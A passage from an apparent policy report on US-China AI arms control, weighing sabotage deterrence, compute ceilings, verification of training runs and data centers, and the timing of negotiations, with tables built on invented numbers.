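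Critics doubt that deterrence through sabotage would work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act. They might miss a dangerous project that relied on better algorithms rather than a huge data center, or attack a harmless one. Peter Wildeford made a broader case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Sabotage may also achieve little, because a company can keep copies of a model elsewhere and start again.

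A deeper problem with the comparison to nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a government to strike before its rival's project succeeds, on the basis of uncertain intelligence. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it is sure an attack has happened. Sabotage can also bring a direct gain, whereas nuclear retaliation only punishes. If China is eight months behind, an attack that sets American companies back eight months lets it catch up. *Before parity* notes that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it thinks it is. MAIM may therefore be least stable when the gap is widest.

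However, even an unreliable threat of sabotage would give Washington a reason to make a deal before China caught up, because American companies would have something to lose while they were still far ahead.

### A freeze and an equal ceiling

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the leading country's largest training run uses 100 units of compute and the follower's uses 25. The leader's largest run doubles in compute every six months. The follower's may grow at the same pace, faster if it is catching up, or more slowly if it cannot get enough chips.

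| Leader / follower | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal; follower doubles every four months | 100 / 25 | 400 / 200 | 1,600 / 1,600 |
| No deal; follower doubles every six months | 100 / 25 | 400 / 100 | 1,600 / 400 |
| No deal; follower doubles once a year | 100 / 25 | 400 / 50 | 1,600 / 100 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 / 25 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 25 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
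| Equal ceiling of 400 | 100 / 25 | 400 / 100 | 400 / 400 |

In the last two rows, the follower doubles every six months until it reaches the ceiling.

A follower that expects to draw level in two years, as in the first row, will reject a freeze. It might accept one if it expects its rival's lead to grow from four times to 16 times otherwise, as in the third row. Today's gap is the same in all three rows, which is why a count of forces on the day of signing was a poor guide to what Moscow would accept. The current gap in AI is likely to be a poor guide to what Beijing would accept.

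An equal ceiling is much better for the follower. With a ceiling of 100, the leader has to stop at once while the follower catches up within a year. A ceiling of 400 lets both grow and preserves the leader's advantage for longer. The two sides could therefore bargain over the height of the ceiling, and they would not have to be equal when they signed.

Chip controls complicate this. If they slowed the follower to one doubling a year, it would take four years to reach a ceiling of 400, while the leader would take one. Although the ceiling would be the same for both, the leader's advantage would grow from 4:1 to 8:1 in the first year, and the follower would need three more years to catch up.

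The ceiling also covers only the size of a training run. Suppose algorithms improve enough each year to double what developers get from a unit of compute. After two years, a run of 100 units would match a run of 400 units at the start. If the leader's algorithms were twice as good as the follower's, the leader would keep a two-to-one advantage under the same ceiling. And a country with fifty times as many chips could run fifty times as many copies of its finished models. SALT I had the same weakness, because it limited launchers but not the warheads on them.

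### What monitors could see

An agreement that needed no inspectors would have to limit things that outsiders can count, and AI has a few of these. A data center for the largest models takes many months to build and can use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But the closer something is to the model itself, the harder it is for outsiders to observe.

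| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders could see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Construction, power supply, cooling | Chips spread over many smaller sites |
| Advanced chips | Factory output, licensed exports | Smuggled chips, rented computing |
| Size of a training run | Very little without access to the site | Runs split into parts or disguised as ordinary business |
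| Algorithms | Published research, released models | Improvements that companies keep secret |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of released models | Models that companies use only internally |

Dual use is a harder problem for AI than it was for missiles. A silo has one purpose, so counting silos was enough. The same chips can run a model for customers during the day and train a model at night, and satellite images can't show which they are doing. A finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. This is worse than the problem of hidden bombs, which the Soviet government acknowledged in 1955.

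Developers can make AI more capable without a larger training run in several ways besides improving algorithms. They can select better training data, distill a rival's model, give a model more time to work on each question, or combine many copies into a team. A limit on compute would therefore slow progress but not stop it by itself, and the limit would have to fall over time to hold capability steady.

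*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each run, and inspectors could check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. In principle, inspectors could learn whether a run broke the rules without learning everything about the model. But the scheme needs trustworthy hardware in nearly every large data center and access to chips after they leave the factory. Both governments would worry about spying, as Washington did in 1964 when it considered letting Soviet inspectors see its warheads.

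McGuire concludes that any agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". He is probably right about a ban on secret algorithms, but a limit on very large data centers would be much easier to check. The limit's usefulness would depend on how much computing power dangerous models need and how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount.

### Wait, press ahead, sign early or refuse

The best reason to wait for parity is that equal rules are easier to accept and to keep. A country that has caught up also has more to lose if the race continues. But by waiting, the two sides would reach parity at a much higher level. In the first row of the example, they reach it at 1,600 units, 16 times the leader's level today. U.S. policy is also to prevent parity. An American government that refused to negotiate before parity while using chip controls to postpone it might never negotiate.

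McGuire would do nearly the opposite. He wants a dialogue confined to safety, along with "maximum pressure" through export controls, so that China falls further behind and loses hope of catching up. He argues that Beijing would then accept limits because it would value even modest constraints on American AI. His argument fits the example. It also fits the naval treaty of 1922, which Japan signed partly because it expected to do worse in an open race, and Moscow's refusal to accept a freeze while it was catching up.

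But McGuire's plan has weak points. He expects China to comply because superior American models would help detect cheating, but he doesn't explain how they would find a secret training run. A wider gap would also give Beijing a stronger motive for sabotage. And if the United States were two years ahead, it might see no reason to limit itself, even if it had intended to when it tightened the controls.

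McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders have not been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he thinks made American and Soviet leaders take the danger seriously. The hot line and the test ban followed within a year of the crisis. The Soviet Union was still far behind in nuclear forces, so if he is right, fear did more than parity to bring about those agreements. He does not recommend waiting for an AI disaster to have the same effect.

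The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), whose critique of SALT I appears earlier in this report, would prefer that the United States sign nothing. NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing strongly favors arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat" and gain an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with McGuire's view that Beijing would resist any agreement that limited its AI, though they could both be right if China wants rules that would bind the United States in practice and leave China free. An intention to cheat matters less when cheating is easy to detect or brings little gain, so NIPP's objection is strong against a ban on secret research but fairly weak against a limit on enormous data centers.

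The case for acting before the gap closes is that the United States has more to offer now than it will later. *Before parity* describes a "narrow window" for shaping norms while America is ahead, though it expresses doubt that comprehensive talks can succeed yet. The nuclear record gives some support for going further. Johnson never offered Moscow an equal ceiling on ICBMs, so his failure to get a freeze does not show that such an offer would have failed.

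An offer of equal ceilings on AI would face opposition in Washington, where Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing would probably ask for the chips it needs to reach the ceiling. The United States would have to sell China some of the chips it now withholds, or persuade Beijing to accept a ceiling it could not reach for years.
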